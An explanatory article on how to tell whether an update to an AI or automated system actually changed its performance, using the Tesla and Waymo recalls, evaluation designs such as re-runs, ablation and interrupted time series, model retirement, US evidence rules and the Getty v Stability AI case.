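Suppose a robotaxi fleet averages four complaints a month, with the number varying only by chance, and its managers release a software fix after any month with eight or more. That happens in about one month in 20, and those months average 8.7 complaints. Even if the fix does nothing, the following month still averages four, a drop of 54%. The following month also has fewer than eight complaints 19 times out of 20, so the managers would nearly always conclude that the fix had worked.

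They could avoid this by leaving the bad month out of the baseline and using the two years before it, which would show an average of four complaints before the fix and four after. An interrupted time series builds on the same idea by using many measurements on both sides of a change. Knowing the mechanism also helps. If engineers find the faulty code and can reproduce the failure, the bad month was not just bad luck, although they still need evidence that the repair removed the fault.

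US courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof that the earlier product was defective. A regulator instead asks whether the repair worked.

### Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled every US car with Autopilot because, in Tesla's words as quoted by NHTSA, the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". It sent out a software update with several changes meant to keep drivers attentive. In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation of the original problem and on the same day opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the update was an adequate remedy.

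The agency did not rely on a crash rate. It had three kinds of evidence, and they differ a good deal in strength.

In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA listed 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In five of them, the driver had accidentally overridden the steering, which cancelled Autosteer but left the cruise control on. The list shows that crashes of this type continued, but without the number of miles driven, it can't show whether the rate went up or down.

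The agency's test centre also compared the old and new software directly. With the camera obscured, it could not identify any difference in when the driver warnings began. This is much better evidence about the fix, because it compares the two versions under the same conditions, without missing mileage data or self-selected drivers. But the result was preliminary, and it covers only the start of the warnings, one of several parts of the remedy.

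ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reports that part of the recall remedy required the owner to opt in, and that a driver could easily reverse it. A before-and-after crash rate for "cars with the remedy" would therefore mix drivers who used the new safeguards with drivers who did not.

By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure counts every car that received the update, whether or not the update changed how anyone drives. NHTSA does not appear to have published a decision on the query, so it was probably still open in late 2026.

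NHTSA sometimes closes a case based on the field record. In April 2026 it ended an investigation of a Tesla feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that the incidents were rare and minor, with no injuries, and that Tesla had released several software fixes. NHTSA added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. Because the incidents were rare and minor, the agency could close the case without establishing how much the fixes had contributed.

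### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, could not blame driver misuse because its cars have no driver, and its engineers identified a specific fault. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo says that earlier versions did not behave this way, so this was a regression in the engineers' sense.

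The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo noticed more incidents in October, and between 5 and 17 November it installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. The fix shipped with other improvements to how the cars behave around school buses, so even a clear drop in violations would not show which change was responsible.

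Violations continued after Waymo's updates. The school district in Austin, Texas, said in a letter dated 20 November, which NHTSA later posted, that there had been five that month since the updates, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Some of those cars may not yet have had the fix, because Waymo installed it gradually. Sorting the incidents into "before" and "after" therefore requires knowing which software version each car was running at the time. There is no such doubt about the violation on 19 December described in The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. It brought Austin's count for the school year to at least 22. Waymo said that it had seen "material improvement" since the update.

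A violation after the fix can also have a new cause. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), citing preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that on 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The software apparently did not repeat the September error, but a child crossing the road would have been in the same danger. The fix may therefore have succeeded if its goal was to repair that one fault, but not if its goal was to stop the cars from passing school buses.

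In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Its stated reason, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, was that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. That count doesn't adjust for exposure, and the two periods differed greatly in length. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and about 50 weeks passed between the fix and the query. If violations had continued at the same weekly pace, about 85% of them would have come after the fix. If 60% did, the weekly rate would have fallen by nearly three quarters, or somewhat less if the summer is excluded, when few school buses run. The count is still a good reason for an inquiry, because a recall is supposed to remove a defect and a lower rate doesn't show that it has.

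The number of times a car meets a stopped school bus is a better denominator than miles. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA, but most of those miles had no school bus in sight. Waymo has said that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, and that they do so more safely than human drivers. The comparison with people also needs a denominator. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin recorded thousands of violations in the school year and that human drivers committed the vast majority, but humans also drive the vast majority of the cars.

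Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). At the autumn 2025 rate of about 1.7 citations a week, Waymo would have received around 34 in 20 weeks of school. Receiving none is fairly strong evidence of improvement if police and school cameras monitored the cars as closely as before and the cars met as many buses. But the date suggests that citations continued for some months after the November fix, so later changes may explain part of the improvement.

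The query was still open on 20 November 2026, when Waymo announced two more recalls, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and one for cars that misjudged hand signals from police and other emergency workers. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo had finished the hand-signal update on 6 November and was still working on the freeway update. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause of the January incident.

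## Designs that separate the change from its surroundings

The crash and citation records were hard to interpret because nobody had arranged a comparison before the software changed. Evaluators who plan ahead can get much clearer evidence. The strongest designs rerun the old version to measure what it would score now. Weaker designs estimate that score from other users, another system or the old version's trend, and each relies on an assumption that evaluators can't fully check with the data.

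### Running both versions at once

In a concurrent re-run, the airline tests its saved March bot alongside the current one in June. Both bots answer the same 500 questions on the same day, and one grader marks all the replies. A stricter grader, an outdated answer key or a new date in the prompt then affects both bots, so most of its effect cancels out in the difference between their scores.

If the March bot answers in the morning and the June bot in the afternoon, the airline has only made a shorter before-and-after comparison, which a server fault at noon could still distort. Sending the questions to the two bots in random order spreads such faults evenly between them. The airline should also shuffle the replies before giving them to the grader.

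Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran old and new versions of two model families on the same 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. Llama 3.1 beat Llama 3 by 1.6 points and Qwen 3 beat Qwen 2.5 by 2.8. More than half the questions were too easy or too hard to show any change. Among the rest, Llama improved on 34% and got worse on 28%, while Qwen improved on 47% and got worse on 39%. Llama got worse in physics and Qwen in law. Asking each question once, at temperature zero, missed 42% of the reliable changes and falsely showed a change on 25% of the other questions.

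A concurrent re-run measures only the combined effect of all the changes. If the June bot has both a new model and new software around it, the re-run can't show how much each contributed.

### Separating the model from the harness

Suppose a developer reports that its new agent solves 70% of a set of tasks, up from 62%, and credits the new model, but it has also rewritten the agent harness. A two-by-two design runs all four combinations of the old and new models with the old and new harnesses.

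| | Old harness | New harness | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 62 | 67 | 5 |
| New model | 64 | 70 | 6 |
| Gain from the model | 2 | 3 | |

The new model accounts for 2 to 3 of the 8 points and the new harness for 5 to 6. Neither effect has a single size because the new harness adds one point more to the new model's score than to the old model's, which statisticians call an interaction. Averaging each range gives 2.5 points for the model and 5.5 for the harness.

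If each score came from 500 independent tasks, the interaction would have a standard error of about 4 points, so a one-point interaction could easily be chance. Using the same tasks in all four cells and comparing them task by task reduces the standard error.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), which tests agents on medical tasks, summarises such grids by the share of score variation that comes from the harness, including the interaction. In the example, that share is 83%, although the harness produced 69% of the gain. The two figures differ because variation depends on squared effects, and squaring exaggerates the larger effect, so a share of variation doesn't measure a share of the improvement.

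Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, call the two-by-two grid the minimal valid design for assigning credit. They ask evaluators to keep the task order, execution environment, marking script, API settings and stopping rules constant. They ran 100 programming tasks twice with each combination of three models and three harnesses. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The ranking of two models reversed between harnesses in six of nine comparisons.

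The reversals are weaker evidence than they look. With the middle harness, Kimi K2.6 led GPT-5.4 by half a point, which is one task in one run. If that task had gone to GPT-5.4 instead, two of the six reversals would disappear. The researchers also chose models that were close together on a leaderboard and harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate, so a large harness effect was likely. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found the opposite pattern across many benchmarks, where the range of model effects was 5.2 times as wide as the range of harness effects. Both ratios depend on which models and harnesses the researchers picked, and neither can replace a developer's own four runs.

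Engineers often tune a harness to the new model. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which a harness tuned to one model scored lower with another. The old model may therefore do badly in the new harness only because the harness wasn't tuned to it, which makes the new model's gain in that harness look larger.

### Undoing one change at a time

Testing every combination of ten changes would take 1,024 runs. Ablation takes eleven, one for the full new system and one with each change undone while the others stay in place. Anthropic used this method to find the harmful length limit in Claude Code's system prompt.

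An ablation measures the effect of a change only with all the other changes in place. In the two-by-two example, undoing the new harness lowers the score by 6 points and undoing the new model lowers it by 3, which add up to 9, although the total gain was 8. Ablation can also miss an effect. If two lines of a prompt both ask for short answers, deleting either one may change nothing, and the evaluator may conclude that neither matters. Anthropic says that its length limit did damage in combination with other prompt changes, so the same test on a different prompt might have shown no effect. Undoing all the suspected changes together is a useful check, because the score should return to the old system's.

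Ablation could also show which part of a harness matters. Zhang and colleagues' fullest harness added self-checking, loop detection, output validation and the ability to return to an earlier state all at once, so their grid can't show which helped. Their proposed next step is to switch single layers on and off.

An airline that kept every intermediate version can also search for the change that lowered the score. It tests the middle version to learn whether the drop came in the first or second half of the changes, then repeats the test within that half. Searching sixteen changes takes only four comparisons, but one misleading result sends the search into the wrong half, and the method assumes that a single change caused most of the drop.

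### Giving the new version to randomly chosen users

Unlike these tests, a randomised rollout, often called an A/B test, involves customers. The airline assigns them to the old or new bot at random and compares complaints or solved problems over the same weeks. Holidays, news and changes in who uses the bot then affect both groups equally, apart from chance.

In an A/B test, the airline has to count a customer who sends twenty messages as one independent result, not twenty. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), on evaluating interactive systems, uses the same difference in average scores for stored tests, simulated conversations and A/B tests, but the independent unit is a prompt in a stored test and a user in an A/B test. Assigning each customer to one bot, rather than assigning each message separately, also keeps the customer's experience with one bot from affecting the results for the other.

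The airline should compare everyone it assigned to each bot, including customers who gave up and phoned. Leaving them out would make the groups differ again, and a worse bot might look better because its unhappiest customers had left. A randomised rollout still measures only the combined effect of all the changes, and it may end before customers have got used to the new version or a rare failure has occurred.

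Releasing an update to everyone at once leaves no comparison group. Tribbia (2026), a Google researcher, notes in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* that marketing, press coverage and seasonal demand all change around a launch. The paper instead compares people who use the same version for different tasks. If an update improves coding more than creative writing, people who mostly code receive a bigger improvement. On artificial data, the method recovered 81 to 88% of a known effect, against 63% for an analysis that did not control for the version. Real data would add a harder problem, because programmers' use might have grown faster than writers' even without an improvement.

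### Rolling out in stages

Companies often release a change region by region, and the regions still waiting can show what would have happened without it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used such a rollout to study Change.org's AI writing tool. It compared countries with and without the tool, adjusting for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all of them in a given week. It found that access to the tool changed the petitions' text but not their outcomes.

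The weakness is that the company usually chooses the order. If the airline starts with its best-run airports, the new bot will look good because those airports are well run. Randomizing the order removes this bias, but ten airports are still only ten units, however many customers pass through them.

*When Less Is More* (2026) studied a firm that lowered its target for employees' use of an AI assistant from 200 queries to 100, branch by branch. The study assumes that, without the switch, employees in those branches would have followed the same trend as employees elsewhere. It also warns that the usual regression may mislead when the effect differs between groups that switch at different times. One reason is that the regression partly compares later branches with ones that have already switched. If the effect is still growing in the early branches, the regression subtracts that growth from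 the estimate. Comparing each newly switched branch only with branches that haven't switched avoids this.

When a change affects everyone on the same date, there is no unaffected group for comparison. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined a company mandate to double output with AI, but did not try to estimate the mandate's effect because other company-wide changes could have happened at the same time. Instead, it compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, which they did on different dates. But developers chose when to start, so someone who started at the beginning of a busy project would seem to have gained from the tool.

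### Comparing with a system that did not change

Suppose the airline updated its bot for everyone and can no longer run the March version. Complaints about the updated model rose from 12% to 18% of conversations. Over the same period, complaints about an unchanged model that handles similar conversations rose from 11% to 15%. The unchanged model serves as a frozen reference, and the difference-in-differences is

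(18 − 12) − (15 − 11) = 2 points.

The correction for Chatbot Arena's harsher voters used the same principle. In this example, the 4 points that cancel out could come from impatient customers or a bad month for flights.

The estimate depends on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the update, complaints about the updated model would also have risen by 4 points. It also depends on whether the changes are compared in points or in proportions. Complaints about the reference rose by 36%, and the same proportional rise from 12% gives 16.4%, so the update would account for 1.6 points instead of 2. The two answers are close because the models started at similar rates. If the reference had instead risen from 3% to 6%, subtraction would attribute a 3-point increase to the update, while a proportional comparison would attribute a 6-point decrease to it. A good reference therefore starts near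 the updated system's rate and serves similar customers.

Subtracting a second change also adds noise. The 95% interval for the 2-point estimate is about −1 to +5 if each percentage comes from 2,000 conversations, and 0.6 to 3.4 if each comes from 10,000.

The airline can test the assumption only on data from before the update. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) compared occupations more and less exposed to language models before and after ChatGPT's release, and estimated the gap between them in each period to see whether it was already changing before the release. If the gap between the airline's two models was already widening before the update, the 2 points may be a continuation of that trend. A steady gap beforehand supports the assumption but can't rule out a shock that affected only one model in the month of the update.

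### Extending the old trend

With no comparison system at all, the airline can still use an interrupted time series, which takes many measurements before and after the change and asks whether the series departed from its earlier path. The usual equation, as given in *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, is

*Yₜ* = *β₀* + *β₁T* + *β₂Xₜ* + *β₃TXₜ* + *εₜ*.

*Yₜ* is the result in week *t*, *T* is the number of weeks since the change (negative before it), and *Xₜ* is 0 before the change and 1 after. *β₀* is the old trend's level at the moment of the change, and *β₁* is its weekly slope. *β₂* is the sudden jump, *β₃* is the change in slope, and *εₜ* is the remaining scatter.

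Suppose complaints were rising by 0.2 points a week and had reached 12% when the airline updated the bot (*β₀* = 12, *β₁* = 0.2). They then jumped by 1.5 points and began to rise 0.1 points a week faster. The average was 9.9% over the 20 weeks before the update and 16.4% over the 20 weeks after. A simple before-and-after comparison would put the update's effect at 6.5 points, but the old trend accounts for 4 of them and the update for about 2.5.

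The analysis assumes that the old trend would have continued, that the airline measured complaints the same way throughout, and that nothing else changed at the same time. *Evaluating the impact of the National Health Insurance Fund oncology benefits package*, a Kenyan study of delays in cancer treatment, says the method is valid only if the last assumption holds.

AI releases often break the assumption that nothing else changed at the interruption. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as the interruption in a series of daily posts by people with AI companions. But OpenAI (2026) says that it withdrew GPT-4o during that release and later restored it. A shift in mood on that date could be a reaction to the new model, to losing the old one, or to both.

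In their tutorial *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) stress that researchers should decide beforehand what kind of effect they expect, such as a jump or a gradual change. Someone who chooses after seeing the graph can nearly always find a shape that fits. They also warn about autocorrelation, meaning that neighbouring weeks tend to resemble each other. Treating the weeks as independent usually makes the results look more certain than they are.

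There is no agreed number of time points. Two on each side are enough to draw the lines, but fitting four coefficients to four points leaves no data for measuring the scatter. The Kenyan study cites one guideline with a minimum of three on each side and another with a minimum of 50 in total, and had 120 itself. *Impact of Beijing healthcare reform on the curative care expenditure of outpatients* recommends at least eight on each side. In *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, the median published series had 48. Eight weeks on each side is a bare minimum for the airline, and complaints that follow the holiday calendar require at least a year of earlier data. Few AI products stay unchanged that long. Claude Code had three harmful changes in about six weeks, too close together for a weekly series to separate.

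Testing a placebo date, on which nothing happened, makes the design stronger. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) fitted its model to scientific writing around ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and then around false dates from 2018 to 2021. In papers on AI, the estimated change in the use of em dashes was 2.35 at the real date and 1.18 at the false date in January 2021. The real date gave the largest change in 19 of 20 comparisons, so the release probably mattered, but the writing was changing before it. A placebo test works best on data that end before the real change, because later data could affect the estimate for the false date.

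The other addition is a comparison series. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) followed several groups of Stack Overflow users before and after ChatGPT's introduction and tested whether each group's change differed from that of a reference group. A significant result means that the group changed differently from the reference group, but the group itself may not have changed. The airline could use its frozen model as the reference, which protects against a shock that affects both the frozen model and the system being evaluated.

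### What has to be kept

Most of these designs fail if the airline throws something away before it knows that it needs it.

| To be able to do this | The airline must have kept |
|---|---|
| Re-run, two-by-two or ablation | A working copy of each version, with its model, system prompt, settings, tools and harness, and the finished prompts to check it against |
| Mark old replies again | The raw replies, the answer key, and the grader's version and instructions |
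| Randomised or staged rollout | Which customers or airports got which version, and when |
| Difference-in-differences | Results for the frozen reference from before the change |
| Interrupted time series | Dated results at regular intervals, and a log of every other change |

Saving a model's raw replies is the simplest safeguard against losing access to it, although they can't show how the model would answer new questions. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) audited its own study of how consistently hosted models extract the structure of instruction files. The study took its measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026, and by 17 August the provider had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models. The study had saved 293 raw outputs, so accuracy could be checked again without calling any model. The most consistent models were not always the most accurate.

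The study ran some prompts in more than one round of testing without recording which result to use. An alternative, equally reasonable rule changed the figures for four of the eight models in the ranking and moved the headline result by 7.1 points. The study also withdrew a claim that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible, because its 60-second time limit may have cut them off. Those models are no longer available, so nobody can confirm the cause.

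### When the provider retires the old model

An airline that rents its model can archive everything except the weights, and the provider decides how long those stay available. As of late 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a model is retired, after which requests to it fail. Anthropic announced on 30 September that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so on 30 November. An earlier version of the policy, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations*, promised at least six months, subject to a footnote. Amazon Bedrock and Google's hosting service set their own dates, so a model may remain available there for longer.

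OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, three months for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal concerns require faster action. But on 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on 14 January 2027, three months later. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

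Test records on a provider's servers can disappear too. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for its hosted evaluation tools, including graders, and for stored prompts. A provider can also remove a setting while keeping the model. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature, so an airline that wants to repeat an old test exactly has to record which API version it used.

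Retiring a model can also create a false regression. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that some failures after a retirement were silent because the software caught the error and presented it as the model's output. A test harness that does this would mark failed requests as wrong answers.

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) matched 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical papers to the models' retirement dates. In 42% of cases, the model had already been retired when the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years. Of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, 57 appeared after its retirement. The count treats GPT-4o as having no retirement date, which was correct when the researchers checked. The October announcement could raise the share to as much as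 56%, depending on how many of the 1,318 mentions of GPT-4o come from papers published after mid-January 2025.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. This makes it possible in principle to re-run an old model later, but doesn't give outsiders access to it. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paid users can still use that model and researchers can request it through the API, but Anthropic has not promised the same for other models.

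Wolfrath and colleagues recommend open-weight models for work that others must be able to repeat, with the weights archived beside the paper. An airline that prefers a rented model can run the old and new versions side by side only until the notice period ends and the provider retires the old one. It should include an open-weight model on its own machine in that run, because it can measure that model again later.

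## How courts treat before-and-after evidence about AI systems

Lawsuits usually concern past events, and the AI system involved may no longer exist in the same form. For example, a passenger might say that an airline's bot promised her a refund in March 2024, but the airline has since changed the bot several times and the provider has retired the model behind it. If her expert tests the bot today, the before-and-after comparison lacks its first measurement, so the expert has to infer what the earlier version did from how the current one behaves.

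A developer wants to know how often a system fails, but a court may only have to decide whether it failed once, with one person. In a civil case, the court decides whether that failure more likely than not happened.

### What an expert's test has to show in a US court

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in US federal courts. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* lists its four requirements: the testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply those methods reliably to the facts. The requirements grew out of *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 decision in which the Supreme Court told trial judges to screen scientific testimony before a jury hears it. The court suggested asking whether anyone has tested the method, whether other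 scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it.

The rule changed in 2023 because many courts had treated its requirements as questions of weight, which means that they let the testimony in and left the jury to decide how much to believe. That is the explanation in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) by Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules. The amended rule requires whoever offers the testimony to first persuade the judge that it more likely than not meets the requirements.

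Suppose the airline sues its provider, and the airline's expert testifies that the June bot was worse than the March bot because its score fell from 80% to 74%. The 500 questions might count as sufficient data, and McNemar's test is a reliable method. But if the airline replaced its grader in April and the expert ignored the change, the expert has not applied the method reliably to the facts, and the judge could exclude the testimony.

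"More likely than not" is a different standard from the statistician's 5% threshold. An expert who told a jury that a *p*-value of 0.04 means a 96% chance that the bot got worse would be wrong. The airline could still win with a *p*-value of 0.08, because the judge or jury weighs the test together with the other evidence, such as the provider's own log of changes.

A party may also offer a test as a re-enactment of the event. US courts then ask whether the test conditions were substantially similar to those of the event. The conditions don't have to be identical, and a minor difference usually affects how much weight the test gets, not whether the jury sees it. Courts require less similarity when a test only illustrates a general principle, such as that a language model can answer the same question in two ways. For a chatbot, the conditions would include the model version, the system prompt,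 the settings and tools, the customer's wording and any date in the prompt. Earlier sections showed how much each of these can change an answer, so an expert can't assume that a difference in one of them is minor.

### Output that no expert vouches for

Some evidence about an AI system is a record of what it produced. Under Rule 901, the party offering a record needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims. For a process or system, Rule 901(b)(9) requires evidence that it "produces an accurate result". Furman describes this threshold as significantly lower than the one for reliability, so meeting it is not enough when a party wants the court to treat an AI system's conclusion as true. Lawyers disagree about whether a rule on authenticity should mention accuracy, and *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines what would happen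 if the committee removed 901(b)(9).

A passenger who offers a transcript to show that an airline's chatbot promised her a refund needs to prove only that the transcript is genuine, not that the promise was correct. But if the airline offers the marks that an AI grader gave to 500 replies, it is asking the court to accept the grader's judgement, which is much closer to an expert's opinion.

Rule 702 clearly applies if an expert who relied on the grader testifies. It is less clear what applies if the airline calls a technician who ran the grader but doesn't know how it works. To close this gap, the committee drafted a new Rule 707, which would hold AI output offered without an expert to the same four requirements. It published the first draft for comment from August 2025 to February 2026. Some commentators said that courts did not face this problem yet. Others, including the American Civil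 Liberties Union, said that they already did, especially in criminal cases. Many objected that "machine-generated" covered too much. The American Association for Justice warned that the rule could cover ordinary location data and surveillance footage.

The committee's redraft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead. It would ordinarily require an expert after all, although in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies with a low rate of error. The accompanying note suggests what judges should consider, and several of the items concern change over time:

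- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case;
- what records the system keeps and what it deletes;
- whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether the other side can get access to it.

An AI grader would do badly on most of these if the airline accessed it by a general model name and the provider has since replaced the model. The airline could not run the old model again, and a validation study from last year might have tested a different one.

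None of this is law. The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said adoption was more than three years away at the earliest. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reported that outside experts who spoke to the committee in October struggled to separate AI output from the ordinary use of software. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Judges still have the older rules, and they can use the items in the note as questions without adopting it.

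### Fixes made after the harm

When a company repairs its AI system after an accident, it creates a before-and-after comparison, but Federal Rule of Evidence 407 limits how a claimant can use it. If a later measure would have made the earlier harm less likely, the claimant can't use it to prove negligence, a defect, or the need for a warning. The rule exists partly so that companies don't delay repairs for fear of how they will look in court. Courts can still admit the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it.

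Suppose the bot shows one passenger another's booking in May, and the airline adds a filter in June. The passenger can't use the filter to prove that the May bot was defective. The best evidence of the filter's effect is a concurrent re-run of the bot with and without it, but this would also reveal the repair to the jury, so a judge may exclude the results with the filter. The passenger could still offer the May version's results alone and compare them with what a careful airline should have achieved.

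Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the harm. If the airline loosened its filter in April and the leak happened in May, the rule does not exclude evidence of the April change. The passenger would still need to show that the loosening caused the leak. The re-run with and without the old filter would be the natural way to do that.

### Losses measured before and after

Lawyers also use "before-and-after" for a method of estimating damages. The claimant compares its earnings before and after the wrong and claims the difference. As with the airline's test scores, the earlier figure may not match what the claimant would have earned afterwards without the wrong.

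Suppose, in an invented case, that the provider promised the airline a snapshot and replaced it without notice. The airline's bot sold $200,000 of seat upgrades a month in the six months before the change and $170,000 a month in the six months after. Over the same period, upgrades sold by telephone, without the bot, fell 10%, from $100,000 a month to $90,000. If the bot's sales would have fallen by the same 10% anyway, they would have been $180,000 a month, so the provider's change cost the airline $10,000 a month, or $60,000 over the six months. Simply subtracting the bot's sales after the change from its sales before would put the loss at $30,000 a month, or $180,000.

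Even the smaller figure may be too high, because some customers frustrated by the bot probably phoned instead. The airline did not lose their purchases, which would also have raised telephone sales and hidden part of the general decline.

A claimant doesn't have to prove the amount of its loss exactly. But a court can reject an estimate that attributes the entire fall to the defendant when there is evidence of other causes and the expert didn't try to account for them. An expert can try to do so with the designs in the previous section, such as difference-in-differences and interrupted time series.

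### Getty Images v Stability AI

A 2025 English case shows how a court decided which version of an AI system did something. Getty Images licenses photographs, and those on its websites carry a visible watermark reading Getty Images or iStock. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written prompts, was trained on some of these photographs and sometimes produced pictures with a distorted copy of the watermark. Getty claimed, among other things, that this infringed its trade marks.

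In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (Smith, 2025), which came before the High Court judge Joanna Smith in June 2025, both sides agreed that Getty had to prove its case separately for each version of the model. Stability had trained the versions on different data and filtered that data differently, so one version might produce watermarks when another did not. Getty had to show that each version had more likely than not produced at least one picture with each kind of watermark in the UK. The relevant date in law is when the use of the mark began, but nobody could say when each version had first produced a watermark, so the judge used the release dates.

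English courts handled the testing differently from the American rules above, under which parties contest whether the jury should hear an expert. The parties exchanged formal notices of their experiments in December 2024 and replies in January. The court then allowed them to rely on the experiments, and the two technical experts wrote joint statements of what they agreed on. At trial, the parties argued about how much the tests proved.

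### Whose prompts

Professor Farid, Getty's expert, worked with the company's solicitors to run prompts through seven versions. Some prompts were captions copied word for word from Getty's websites, and others were captions that ChatGPT had reworded. Ms Varty, who gave evidence for Getty, wrote the rest. Several of hers imitated the style of a Getty caption, and a few were short phrases that included "news photo" or "vector art". She accepted in cross-examination that she was only interested in getting the models to produce watermarks.

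The table gives the number of watermarked pictures from these experiments that Getty relied on. The last column includes only those from prompts the judge accepted as realistic, which were the ones containing "news photo" or "vector art".

| Version | Released | Pictures with watermarks | From realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.2 | August 2022 | 19 | 4 |
| v1.3 | August 2022 | 16 | 4 |
| v1.4 | August 2022 | 22 | 4 |
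| v2.0 | November 2022 | 16 | 2 |
| v2.1 | December 2022 | 22 | 3 |
| SD XL 1.0 | July 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| v1.6 | November 2023 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros came after 2,600 attempts with prompts designed to produce watermarks. The other rows count the pictures Getty chose to rely on, not attempts, so they are not rates. But Farid agreed that watermarks became less frequent from version to version.

Only 17 of the 95 pictures came from prompts that the judge thought ordinary users would write. The prompts she rejected included copied captions. Getty argued that people paste captions into image generators to get a similar picture without paying for a licence, and it had evidence that its own customers did this. Of 470,000 prompts that users typed into Getty's own AI image generator, 690 shared at least five words with a caption. Stability answered with 10,000 prompts from users of its own models, collected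 under a protocol Getty had agreed to and on dates Getty had picked.

| Words matching a Getty caption | Getty's generator, per 10,000 prompts | Stable Diffusion, per 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 15 | 1 |
| 10 or more | 8 | 0 |
| 15 or more | 5 | 0 |
| 20 or more | 3 | 0 |

The single match was "a flower in the middle of the desert", which anyone might write. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If Stable Diffusion's users had pasted captions of ten words or more as often as Getty's customers did, we would expect about eight in the 10,000 prompts, and the probability of finding none would be about one in 3,000. Smith concluded that the two groups behave differently. When Getty objected that the sample was too small, she pointed out that Getty had agreed to it beforehand and had not proposed a larger one.

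The sample also covers only three days in March and April 2025 and only users of SD XL 1.0 and v1.6, the two newest versions in the case. People who tried v1.4 in August 2022, when image generators were a novelty, may have written quite different prompts. The sample is good evidence about users of the later versions but weaker evidence about users of the earlier ones, for which infringement was a live issue.

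### One watermark or a rate of watermarks

Both sides' experts agreed that Getty's experiments showed only that certain prompts can produce a watermark. Professor Brox, who testified for Stability, called this a "proof of existence". The experiments could not show how often watermarks appear, and the experts thought the results probably overstated the frequency because Getty's captions had been in the training data.

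Stability's own test, by contrast, produced no watermarks. The company randomly selected 1,000 prompts from a public collection written by users of the earliest versions, and requested 4,000 pictures from each of four versions. The experts thought this probably understated how often watermarks appeared, because the collection may lean towards artists. Smith found the test of extremely limited value.

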